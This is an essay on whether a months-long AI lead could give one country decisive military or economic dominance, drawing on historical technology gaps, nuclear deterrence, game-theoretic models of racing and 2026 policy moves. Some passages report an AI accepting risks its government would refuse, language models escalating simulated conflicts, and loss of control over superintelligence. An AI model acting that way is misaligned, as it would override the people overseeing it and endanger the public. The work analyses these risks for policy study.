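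Britain's controls did not stop its textile technology from spreading. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States having memorized the design of the machines, and he soon had a mill running in Rhode Island. By 1900 the United States made 24 percent of the world's manufactured goods and Britain 19 percent. Germany had also overtaken Britain by 1913. Britain's lead had given it the strongest navy and helped it build the largest empire, but never allowed it to dictate to other industrial powers.

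Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that changes of leadership between countries depend most on how widely each country spreads general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers. These technologies keep improving, have many uses and make other inventions more valuable. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through much more of its economy, and its productivity pulled ahead. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, but American businesses adopted computers more widely than Japanese ones did.

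Ding thinks the key is to train large numbers of ordinary engineers, because spreading a technology requires many competent people, not just the few brilliant ones who invent it. Britain's mechanics' institutes offered workers evening lectures, and American universities set up computer science degrees.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses Ding's book and includes several objections along with his reply. Daniel Drezner points out that Ding's theory works best in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technology will prove general-purpose. The benefits also take decades to arrive, longer than most politicians plan for.

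David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because it had far fewer people. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that the Japanese challenge was real. In the early 1990s, Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's, with about 85 percent of its output per person. China's economy is now at about 65 percent and is further behind in efficiency. These figures show that Japan was a serious rival, but with half of America's population, it would have needed twice the output per person to draw level. Kang's explanation may therefore account for part of what Ding attributes to computers.

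If Ding is right, reaching AGI six months early would matter much less than what a country's businesses did with it over the next 20 years. Ding expects the United States to do better than China at this, because more of its workers and companies have the necessary software skills. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception, since it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Companies that adopted electric motors needed electricians, whom the country had to train first. Renting a capable AI agent provides the skill along with the tool, though a company may still take years to reorganise its work around the agent.

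### Turning technology into military power

Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the same idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power*, using electricity as their main example. Electricity changed almost everything armies and navies did, from communications to submarines and the aiming of guns, but the changes took decades and favoured countries with strong civilian electrical industries, which could supply the equipment and the people to run it. On this view, an army would gain less from a laboratory with the best AI model than from an economy full of firms that know how to use AI.

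Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that some military innovations spread faster than others because they differ in how much money they take and how far an armed force has to reorganise to use them. Expensive innovations favour rich countries. Those that require a lot of reorganisation often favour newcomers, whose officers are less committed to the old way of fighting.

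Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but it was the United States and Japan that learned to fight whole battles with carriers. Pioneers can also damage their own position. When Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, the new battleship outclassed every older one, including those in Britain's own fleet, the largest in the world. This erased most of Britain's lead, and Germany had a ship of the same type in service three years later.

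AI doesn't fit neatly into Horowitz's categories because the best models are very expensive to train but cost almost nothing to copy. An army that steals or downloads a good model therefore avoids most of the financial cost, and its main difficulty is reorganising to use it.

### When a technological lead did bring conquest

Between 1800 and 1914, the share of the world's land that Europeans and their former colonies controlled rose from about 35 percent to 84 percent. Technology was a large part of the reason. In the First Opium War (1839–1842), British steamships attacked Chinese forts and towed warships up rivers that sailing ships could not easily use. In 1841 an expedition up the Niger River lost about a third of its European members, mostly to fever. In 1854 another expedition took quinine daily to prevent malaria, and none of its European members died. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898,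 a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 men and lost 48.

These cases are evidence that technological leads can bring domination. They differ from the nuclear monopoly mainly in the size of the gap. Practical steamboats date from 1807, but Chinese arsenals did not begin building steamships until the 1860s. The European powers also had thousands of guns and could replace them, while the United States had 13 atomic bombs in 1947.

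Conquest failed where the technological gap closed. Ethiopia bought tens of thousands of modern rifles, some from Italy, and used them to defeat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Japan industrialised after 1868 and defeated Russia in 1905. No European power gained a comparable advantage over the others, because each could copy a new gun or ship within a few years.

The Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru is a more extreme example, and participants in KatjaGrace's reading group argued over what it shows. Some took it as proof that a few hundred men with better technology could defeat an empire. Others replied that smallpox killed much of the population and that many local people fought on the Spanish side. Kokotajlo thinks the allies make the example stronger, because an AI seeking power might also work through human factions and so not need its own army. But disease contributed greatly to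 the conquest, and AI has no obvious equivalent to disease unless someone uses it to make one.

These conquests suggest that AI could widen the gap between the leading countries and the rest even if the United States and China stayed closely matched. A country without chips or engineers might be in a position closer to Sudan's than Germany's.

### Past lead times

Bostrom looked in *Superintelligence* at how long it took the runner-up to match the leader in six technologies that the superpowers considered strategically important. The third country to arrive is also worth noting:

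| Technology | Leader | Runner-up | Gap | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
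| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

In Bostrom's table, the second country arrived about 26 months after the leader on average, and the third between five and 42 years after. The table dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953, but the 36-month gap it lists matches the 1955 test. Earlier gaps were much longer. By Bostrom's account, China kept silk production to itself for more than 2,000 years, and Europeans took about 1,000 years to work out how to make porcelain.

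Today's AI lead of about seven months is fairly short compared with the others in this table, and the lead of one to two years in superconducting qubits is close to the average. The leads of four months or less brought mostly prestige. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 also sped up the American effort, because it alarmed Americans so much that Congress created NASA within a year and spent heavily on science education.

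But Bostrom argues that such gaps would matter much more if progress suddenly sped up. Suppose that AI takes a year to go from human level to superintelligence, and that the leader starts six months before its rival. After nine months, the leader's AI reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which it drives most of its own improvement. The leader has superintelligence in month 12, while the rival will not reach even the crossover until month 15. Although the two efforts overlap for six months, the leader may still have time to disable the rival's project.

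Governments that held a large advantage often hesitated to use it, as Truman did. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more willing than a human group to use it, for example because it might care less about risk. A government's AI might therefore accept a gamble that the government would refuse, such as an even chance of ruling the world or losing everything.

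### How fast progress would have to be

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent researchers could quickly turn an AI lead of months into a technological lead of decades. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's crushed the world's fourth-largest army.

A seven-month lead equals 30 years of progress at the old pace only if progress becomes about 50 times as fast. At the present pace, about 1.4 times the old one, it equals about ten months. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of progress in a decade, or ten times the old pace, which would make a seven-month lead equal to almost six years. That is far shorter than the colonial gaps, but in the six years from 1939 to 1945 armed forces went from propeller-driven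 fighters to jets and the atomic bomb.

However, a six-year lead in knowledge is not the same as a six-year lead in equipment. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them in construction and plant operation, and had produced only a few bombs by the end of 1945. The coalition in the Gulf War had spent two decades building its aircraft and missiles.

Suppose that a new weapon used to take five years to design and five years to produce in useful numbers. If AI makes design 50 times as fast and production twice as fast, the weapon takes about 2.6 years, and a rival seven months behind has its own soon after. If production becomes ten times as fast, the weapon takes about seven months, and the leader has it when the rival has barely begun to design its own. An intelligence explosion would therefore make the nuclear monopoly a poor comparison only if it also sped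 up factories, or if the decisive weapon could be made without them.

Kokotajlo's example of a 30-year lead has a similar problem. He thought that the Germany of 1939, if sent back to 1910, could conquer the world. A reader objected that its tanks would run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not supply a 1939 army. Kokotajlo thought that Germany would seize enough resources to adapt, but later admitted that the reader might be right.

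Even a 30-year technological lead does not guarantee control of a country. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, most of the heavy weapons there dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s. The Taliban government fell within weeks, but the Taliban returned to power 20 years later.

Software is the best candidate for a weapon that needs no factory. A new way to break into computer networks can work on the day an AI finds it, and an attacker with enough chips can use it against thousands of targets at once. In that respect, a lead of months in AI is more like Ultra than the atomic bomb. It could greatly help a country that already has strong armed forces, until the other side finds and fixes the flaw. The other side would have its own AI to help find it, though that AI would be about seven months behind the leader's.

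## Military dominance, nuclear deterrence and the response of rivals

China has about 600 nuclear warheads, and even a few exploding over American cities could kill more Americans than any war has. As long as China could launch those few after being attacked, no lead in drones, software or intelligence would let the United States dictate to it, and the reverse is also true. Strategists call this ability to survive an attack and hit back a second-strike capability, and a country that wants a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power has to eliminate it.

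Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence could give its first owner a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. Military power would have to jump so quickly that rivals had no time to develop their own superintelligence, and the jump would have to stop a nuclear-armed rival from credibly threatening retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use the term "subnuclear dominance" for a lesser advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence in place. For example, a country might have a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's power grid but still be deterred by the rival's nuclear missiles.

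### How complete a disarming strike would have to be

Suppose an attacker wants a 90 percent chance that none of 600 warheads lands. If every warhead has the same independent chance of getting through, that chance can be at most about 1 in 5,700. A first strike that destroyed 90 percent of the warheads, followed by a defence that stopped 90 percent of the rest, would let six through on average. The strike and the defence would each have to be about 98.7 percent effective to meet the target.

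The real calculation is more complicated. Some Chinese warheads sit on missiles that can't reach the United States, which helps the attacker. But failures tend to come in clusters, because one undetected submarine could launch a dozen missiles. The attacker also can't rehearse the operation and has to get it right the first time. A president willing to lose a city could accept a less effective strike, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States would run that risk even for victory over China.

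### Submarines and quantum sensors

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to destroy because the attacker has to find them first. The United States keeps about half of its deployed warheads at sea, and China has six submarines that carry long-range nuclear missiles.

A steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and patrol aircraft have used this to look for submarines since the Second World War. Their detectors typically work within about a kilometre. Quantum magnetometers, which measure the field by its effect on atoms, can be far more sensitive. But the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive detects the same submarine only ten times as far away. Waves and solar activity also create magnetic noise, which a more sensitive sensor picks up too and which can easily mask a distant submarine. AI could help by comparing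 readings from many sensors and subtracting the noise they share.

Even a range of ten kilometres would leave a lot of water to search. An aircraft that flies at 400 kilometres per hour and detects submarines within one kilometre on either side covers 800 square kilometres an hour. It would need about six months of non-stop flying to search the South China Sea once. With a ten-kilometre range it would need 18 days, so 18 aircraft could do it in a day. Such a fleet would seriously threaten the Chinese submarines that patrol there. But the world's oceans are about 100 times larger, the submarines keep moving, and China would see the aircraft coming.

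China is working on such sensors too. In 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese researchers had tested a quantum magnetometer hanging from a drone off the coast of Shandong. Quantum gravity sensors are less promising for detecting submarines, because a submerged submarine weighs the same as the water it displaces, so it hardly changes the local gravity. Some quantum sensors would help submarines hide, since a submarine with a very accurate quantum accelerometer could navigate for longer without coming near the surface to correct its position.

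OpenAI's paper on AI and international security includes a thought experiment in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, the science would be fifty years ahead of the level planners expected it to reach by the time America's new Columbia-class submarines retire, and the last of the twelve would not yet have gone on its first deployment. A country that takes decades to replace its submarines can't respond quickly to a breakthrough in finding them, though its rival would also need time to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean.

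### Missiles on trucks

China and Russia also carry some of their long-range missiles on trucks. If a truck drives at 60 kilometres per hour for the 30 minutes an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, it could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it started, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. A large warhead might wreck a truck five kilometres away, so an attacker would need more than 30 warheads to be sure of destroying one truck in open country. Trucks that have to stay on roads are easier targets. An attacker could use far fewer warheads by tracking each truck continuously and steering the weapon in flight.

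AI could pick out missile launchers in radar images within seconds, where human analysts might take hours. Launching enough satellites for this surveillance is also feasible, since SpaceX alone has launched more than 10,000 since 2019, though most of them carry internet traffic.

But mobile missiles have been hard to find and destroy in the past. In the Gulf War of 1991, Aschenbrenner's example of an overwhelming technological lead, coalition aircraft spent weeks looking for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and the US Air Force's own survey later could not confirm that they had destroyed a single one. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but China can use decoys and tunnels, and it has much more territory to hide launchers in than Iraq had.

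### Interceptors

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend its territory against long-range missiles. They have hit their targets in 12 of 21 tests. At that success rate, four interceptors fired at each warhead would stop about 97 percent of them, if the failures were independent, so the 44 could engage 11 warheads. An attack with 600 warheads would require 2,400 interceptors, and about 20 warheads would still get through.

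Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles shortly after launch, before they release warheads and decoys. But most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the world at any moment. The American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that stopping ten North Korean missiles launched together would take about 16,000 interceptors.

Aschenbrenner expects far larger numbers. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that AI-run factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile if they expand fast enough. For a few hundred missiles, that means around a million interceptors. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of its best-known model, the PAC-3 for the Patriot system, in 2025, and agreed in January 2026 to raise output to 2,000 a year. The PAC-3 stops shorter-range missiles, so it is only a rough guide to how fast anyone can build interceptors. A manufacturer that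 started at 2,000 a year and doubled its output every six months would need almost five years to make a million. If it doubled its output every month, it would need one year, still longer than the seven-month American lead in AI.

An attacker can use cheap decoys against missile defences, because above the atmosphere a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that such countermeasures could defeat missile defences and submarine hunting, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report his argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* but are less confident about it, since people may be unable to judge what a superintelligence could do. Nobody can rule out a surprise, but that alone doesn't show that a decisive advantage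 is likely.

### Command networks and new weapons

A cyberattack best suits a country with a lead of months, because it requires no new factory. If an AI could block every launch order, it wouldn't matter where the missiles were. But a nuclear power has several ways to send the order, including radio systems separate from the internet. British submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which the captain opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. Militaries can also deliver secret keys by hand, so a codebreaking quantum computer wouldn't by itself let an attacker read or forge launch orders.

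The attacker would have to silence all these channels at once, without a full test beforehand, because a test might give the attack away. The rival could also prepare for the loss of its leaders, as the Soviet Union did by building a system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", to pass on the launch order if a nuclear strike had killed them. Rendall and colleagues think that a state losing ground might find such automation attractive. Such a system would make a disarming attack less likely to succeed but an accidental war more likely.

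Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a rival might react like this even if it was wrong about the threat. A government that believes it could lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to launch them on an ambiguous warning. They also cite experiments in which language models tended to escalate simulated conflicts, which is worrying if generals under time pressure rely on similar models for advice.

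New weapons might destroy nuclear forces at close range. Aschenbrenner suggests that these could be millions or billions of mouse-sized autonomous drones. Ukraine carried out a crude version of such an attack in June 2025, when it smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and struck air bases that house nuclear-capable bombers. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Making drones in the millions is realistic, because Ukraine already does so every year.

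But the planes were parked in the open, and Ukraine said the operation took 18 months to prepare. Very small drones also have short ranges. The Black Hornet, a military reconnaissance drone that weighs about as much as a large mouse, flies for roughly half an hour, so someone has to carry it to within a few kilometres of the target. A swarm would have to get inside silos and tunnels across a whole country and attack them all at once. Superintelligence might improve the batteries and the stealth, but a country would still have to build the drones and get them into place without its rival noticing.

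### Could a lead of months be enough?

Aschenbrenner's best argument is that the leader doesn't need to perfect any one of these methods. A billion superintelligent scientists could work on all of them at once, and several partial successes might add up to a disarming strike. Situational Awareness acknowledges that practical obstacles could slow this down, but maintains that a decisive advantage, even against nuclear weapons, doesn't require "godlike advances".

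Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest on timing. He wrote that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" in AI, but expected older militaries to become hopelessly outclassed within "a matter of years". A rival seven months behind would have its own superintelligence for most of those years. The argument works only if the lead grows rapidly in the meantime, the new factories expand as fast as the research, or the leader uses its early advantage to stop the rival's AI programme.

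Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that the leader can gain a decisive advantage only through a sudden jump in military power that its rivals do not see coming. If the gain is gradual, others can build their own superintelligence and keep up. If everyone can see early on that the gain will be decisive, others have time to interfere.

### What rivals could do before the lead matures

A rival can make its arsenal harder to destroy without any advanced AI. If it doubles its warheads from 600 to 1,200, an attacker can accept only half the chance that each one gets through. China is already building more, and the Pentagon expected it to have over 1,000 by 2030. After the United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty that limited missile defences, Russia developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. It announced tests of both in October 2025. Both weapons go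 around the defences that the United States would have to build.

Rivals can also join forces. If China and Russia both saw American superintelligence as a threat to their survival, the United States would have to disarm both at once. Adding Russia's roughly 1,700 deployed warheads to China's 600 lowers the acceptable chance of failure per warhead to about 1 in 22,000. Coalitions can also help the leader, since the most advanced chips and the machines that make them come mostly from American partners.

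Rivals would probably prefer to steal the leader's model, which would let them keep pace. If they can't, Katzke and Futerman argue, they may decide to attack the project. They list three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have less reason to race. The United States might hide the project, which is hard because data centres show up on satellite images. Or China might think it could win, which requires a close race with no time to spare for safety.

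A government that chose to attack might hope to keep the war limited by using hackers or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, gambling that Washington would not answer with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman report that in one war game about a race to powerful AI, the side that was behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that real governments would do this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power starting a war to stop another from running ordinary-looking computers. There is some historical support for these doubts. In the early 1960s, American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme but let it go ahead, even though China had no bomb to retaliate with. Rendall and colleagues still think that a state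 might risk nuclear war if it saw clear evidence of an intelligence explosion in a rival country. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips and is already the subject of a dispute that could lead to war.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues think that threats of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. Because every state would expect this, none would try.

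They describe a ladder of responses:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly corrupt the training data, the model or the chips, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling or power supply of a data centre.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens other things that the rival values.

Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, which makes covert attacks somewhat harder to detect. Protecting a project is expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. They want governments to announce the escalation ladder in advance, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections, so that rivals don't bomb a site that only runs a chatbot.

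Stuxnet, the computer worm believed to have ruined about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, shows the limits of covert sabotage. Iran replaced the centrifuges, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. A corrupted training run might delay an AI company by a few months, which could be enough to cancel a seven-month lead but not to end a programme.

Critics doubt that a state would know when to act. Even METR, working with Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have to recognise a dangerous acceleration from stolen fragments of information and be confident enough in that judgement to justify attacking a nuclear power. The state might start a needless war by acting on poor evidence, or act too late by waiting for better evidence.

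Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that deterrence through threats of sabotage would require AI projects to keep their security within a narrow range, good enough to stop terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for foreign governments to monitor and damage the projects. They think a world that relied on such threats would have a high risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect companies to use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. If that left missiles as the only means of sabotage, states would have no milder option to try first, and every crisis would start at a high level of escalation.

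Targets may also become harder to choose. Better algorithms, and training methods that spread work over several sites, would make any one data centre less important. Even the Horinger site has only a small share of the compute that Chinese companies can use, some of which they rent abroad. An American attack on a data centre they rent in Thailand would also be an attack on Thailand. Sabotage could probably delay the largest training runs for now, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the extra time might be valuable, but they don't know whether it would be worth the risk of escalation.

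### The race as a game

People who favour racing usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. The middle column below shows the payoffs Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to express this view, which they reject. The right-hand column subtracts 1.5 from the payoffs in every outcome where anyone races, to allow for the risk of a catastrophe that harms both sides.

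| | Prisoner's dilemma | With catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2.5 for the racer, −1.5 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 0.5 each |

In the middle column, a country whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back too. In the right-hand column it gets 2.5 by racing, so it prefers to hold back. Subtracting any amount larger than 1 from the payoff for racing has this effect. The game becomes a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does.

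Holding back still requires a lot of trust. If the rival races, a country gets 0.5 by racing too and −1.5 by holding back. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is at least 80 percent likely to hold back too. If the subtraction is 3 instead of 1.5, a 50 percent chance is enough. The numbers are only illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into anything except their order. But the exercise shows that a government can agree that racing is foolish and still race because it doesn't trust its rival enough.

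Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs differently. They lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1 because of the dangers. They lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because it might not gain a decisive advantage, and raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because the two sides could cooperate on safety. With those numbers, a one-in-three chance that the rival holds back is enough to justify restraint. Much of the difference comes from the value of cooperation, which is hard to estimate because there has been so little of it.

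The table is also based on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger, so a country loses no safety by joining the race against a rival that is already racing recklessly. This is doubtful, because a country is under more pressure to cut corners when it has a competitor. If joining the race raised the risk of catastrophe enough, holding back would be best even against a rival certain to race.

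### When a pause would hold

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) uses a more detailed model to find when two countries would each choose to pause work on superintelligence. A country that races develops it sooner, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control. A country that pauses is slower but keeps control if it wins. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both countries suffer a loss of C.

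In the model's low-uncertainty setting, if two equally capable countries both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later. This is worth 0.5 when the value of winning, W, is set to 1. A country that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning to 82 percent, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is how bad losing control would be. That payoff is less than 0.5 once C is above about 1.6. So a pause holds if both countries think that losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

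The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these thresholds for other values of W:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Cost at which a mutual pause holds | Cost at which a country pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | any cost | 2.0 |

Below the first threshold, both countries race. Between the two thresholds, the game is again a trust dilemma, in which a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Above the second threshold, neither country needs to trust the other.

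The winner's advantage, W, depends partly on nuclear weapons. W is close to 1 only if the winner can dominate the loser completely. If the loser could still retaliate, it would keep its independence, W would be lower, and a pause would be easier to sustain. Officials who tell the public that the winner takes everything make a pause harder to agree on, whether or not they are right.

A large lead also makes a joint pause harder. If one country has a 75 percent chance of winning when both pause, then at W = 1 it will pause to protect its lead if C is at least 0.3. But its rival will break the pause unless C is at least 2.9, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Aschenbrenner hopes that a healthy American lead would leave time for safety work. In this model it might, but the leader would be pausing alone.

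Roussel and colleagues think that governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful, and cite the safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023 onward. That evidence is a little old, and in October Rendall and colleagues found that the Trump administration had shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. The model also leaves out theft, sabotage and war, and lets each country choose only once.

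### What the racers can reply

The strongest argument for racing is that a rival may race anyway and that losing could be permanent, because a surveillance state with superintelligence might never fall. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think either outcome would be ruinous, racing looks safer.

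That conclusion depends on the 20 percent staying the same whatever the United States does. Katzke and Futerman expect inspections and mutual restraint to reduce it, while an American race would probably raise it. Racing would also add a risk of war that the example leaves out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what, because they think no government can be in that position.

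It is also unclear whether China is racing for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell China some of its powerful H200 chips, which would be an odd decision if the two countries were racing. Chinese laboratories also publish the weights of their best models. However, Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence in 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan is not a national programme, but it could become one if Beijing decided that the United States was seeking permanent dominance.

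Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers for a country that races: it can lose, provoke a war, or win but lose control of the AI it has built. Strategists have long experience with the first two, but the third has no precedent in earlier arms races because missiles do not pursue goals of their own. Someone who fears a permanent Chinese victory should be at least as afraid of a permanent loss of control, and a faster race leaves less time to prevent that loss.

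Aschenbrenner's plan is meant to avoid both war and a lasting race. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the benefits of AI, and China would accept limits on its own AI. But China would have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce once the United States had its advantage. If Chinese leaders expect the United States to gain that advantage, they have a reason to act beforehand.

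### Attempts to slow the race in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him. In November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require leading laboratories to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work on their premises. The government could block dangerous training runs, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

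The waiting period would slow the feedback loop just as a new model starts to speed up research. It would also shorten the American lead in models, which is about seven months. If Chinese companies didn't wait, two or three such delays would shorten it by about four to nine months. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies would also have to wait longer for new American models to learn from.

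After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this.

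A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would reduce the danger of an accidental war, but it wouldn't limit how fast anyone builds AI. A limit on development would need some way to check compliance. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about checking because the largest data centres are easy to see from space and the trust dilemma requires only reasonable confidence that the other side is complying. Outsiders can already estimate the size of a site like Horinger from satellite images. But they can't see whether its chips are serving customers or training a better AI researcher, and inspectors who could tell might also learn commercial and military secrets.

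Rendall and colleagues suggest starting with research on how to keep AI under control, since no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, for much the same reason. The incident channel could be useful even sooner. If a large training run fails or a data centre loses power, the government concerned will want to know whether a rival caused it, and asking before retaliating would be safer.

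## Whether a leader could outgrow the rest of the world

A country that can't disarm its rivals might still dominate them by producing far more than they do. Tom Davidson argued for Forethought in 2025 that if one country produced more than 99 percent of the world's goods and services, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. The United States is on course to produce about 26 percent in 2026, or $31.8 trillion out of $123.6 trillion, according to the International Monetary Fund projections in Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. To reach 99 percent, it would have to increase its output about 300-fold relative to everyone else's.

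### What a head start adds to a country's share

Suppose all countries eventually follow the same path of faster growth, but the leader sets out a year before the others. If output on that path grows by 30 percent a year, the leader's 25 units of output become 32.5 while the others still produce 75, so its share rises to 30 percent (32.5 ÷ 107.5). If output grows tenfold in a year, the leader produces 250 units and its share rises to 77 percent. The same calculation for other growth rates, and for a lead of seven months like the present American one in AI models, gives:

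| Growth on the shared path | Leader's share with a one-year lead | Leader's share with a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 26% | 25% |
| 30 percent a year | 30% | 28% |
| Doubling every year | 40% | 33% |
| Tenfold every year | 77% | 56% |
| Doubling every month | 99.9% | 98% |

A seven-month lead would bring a 99 percent share of world output only if output doubled about every 26 days, compared with roughly every 30 years in recent history. That share would also last only as long as the fast growth did. If growth later returned to 3 percent a year, a one-year lead would again add only 3 percent to the leader's output, and its share would fall back to about 26 percent.

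The leader does much better if the others never speed up. If it grows by 30 percent a year and everyone else by 3 percent, it passes half of world output in about five years and reaches 99 percent in about 25. But reaching 99 percent would require the rest of the world to go 25 years without copying whatever made the leader rich.

### Why growth might accelerate

Davidson's main argument is about how AGI could change economic growth, and it doesn't depend on a lead of months. At present a country can use its output to build more factories but not to produce more workers, so each extra factory eventually adds less. With AGI and capable robots, output could buy labour as well. The added workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers, and research by some of them would raise the productivity of the rest. Davidson expects this growth to be superexponential, though most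 economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

When growth accelerates, a larger economy can pull far ahead of a smaller one that follows the same path years later. Suppose one economy is 50 percent larger than another and both grow by 3 percent a year. The smaller one will take about 14 years to reach the larger one's present size. If it stays 14 years behind on the same path and growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, that lag will amount to seven doublings, and the larger economy will be 128 times the size of the smaller.

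This result rests on treating a smaller economy as a less advanced one. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, which by this reasoning would put Britain 70 years behind, yet British companies use much the same technology as American ones. The argument works only if each country's growth depends entirely on what it produces and invents itself.

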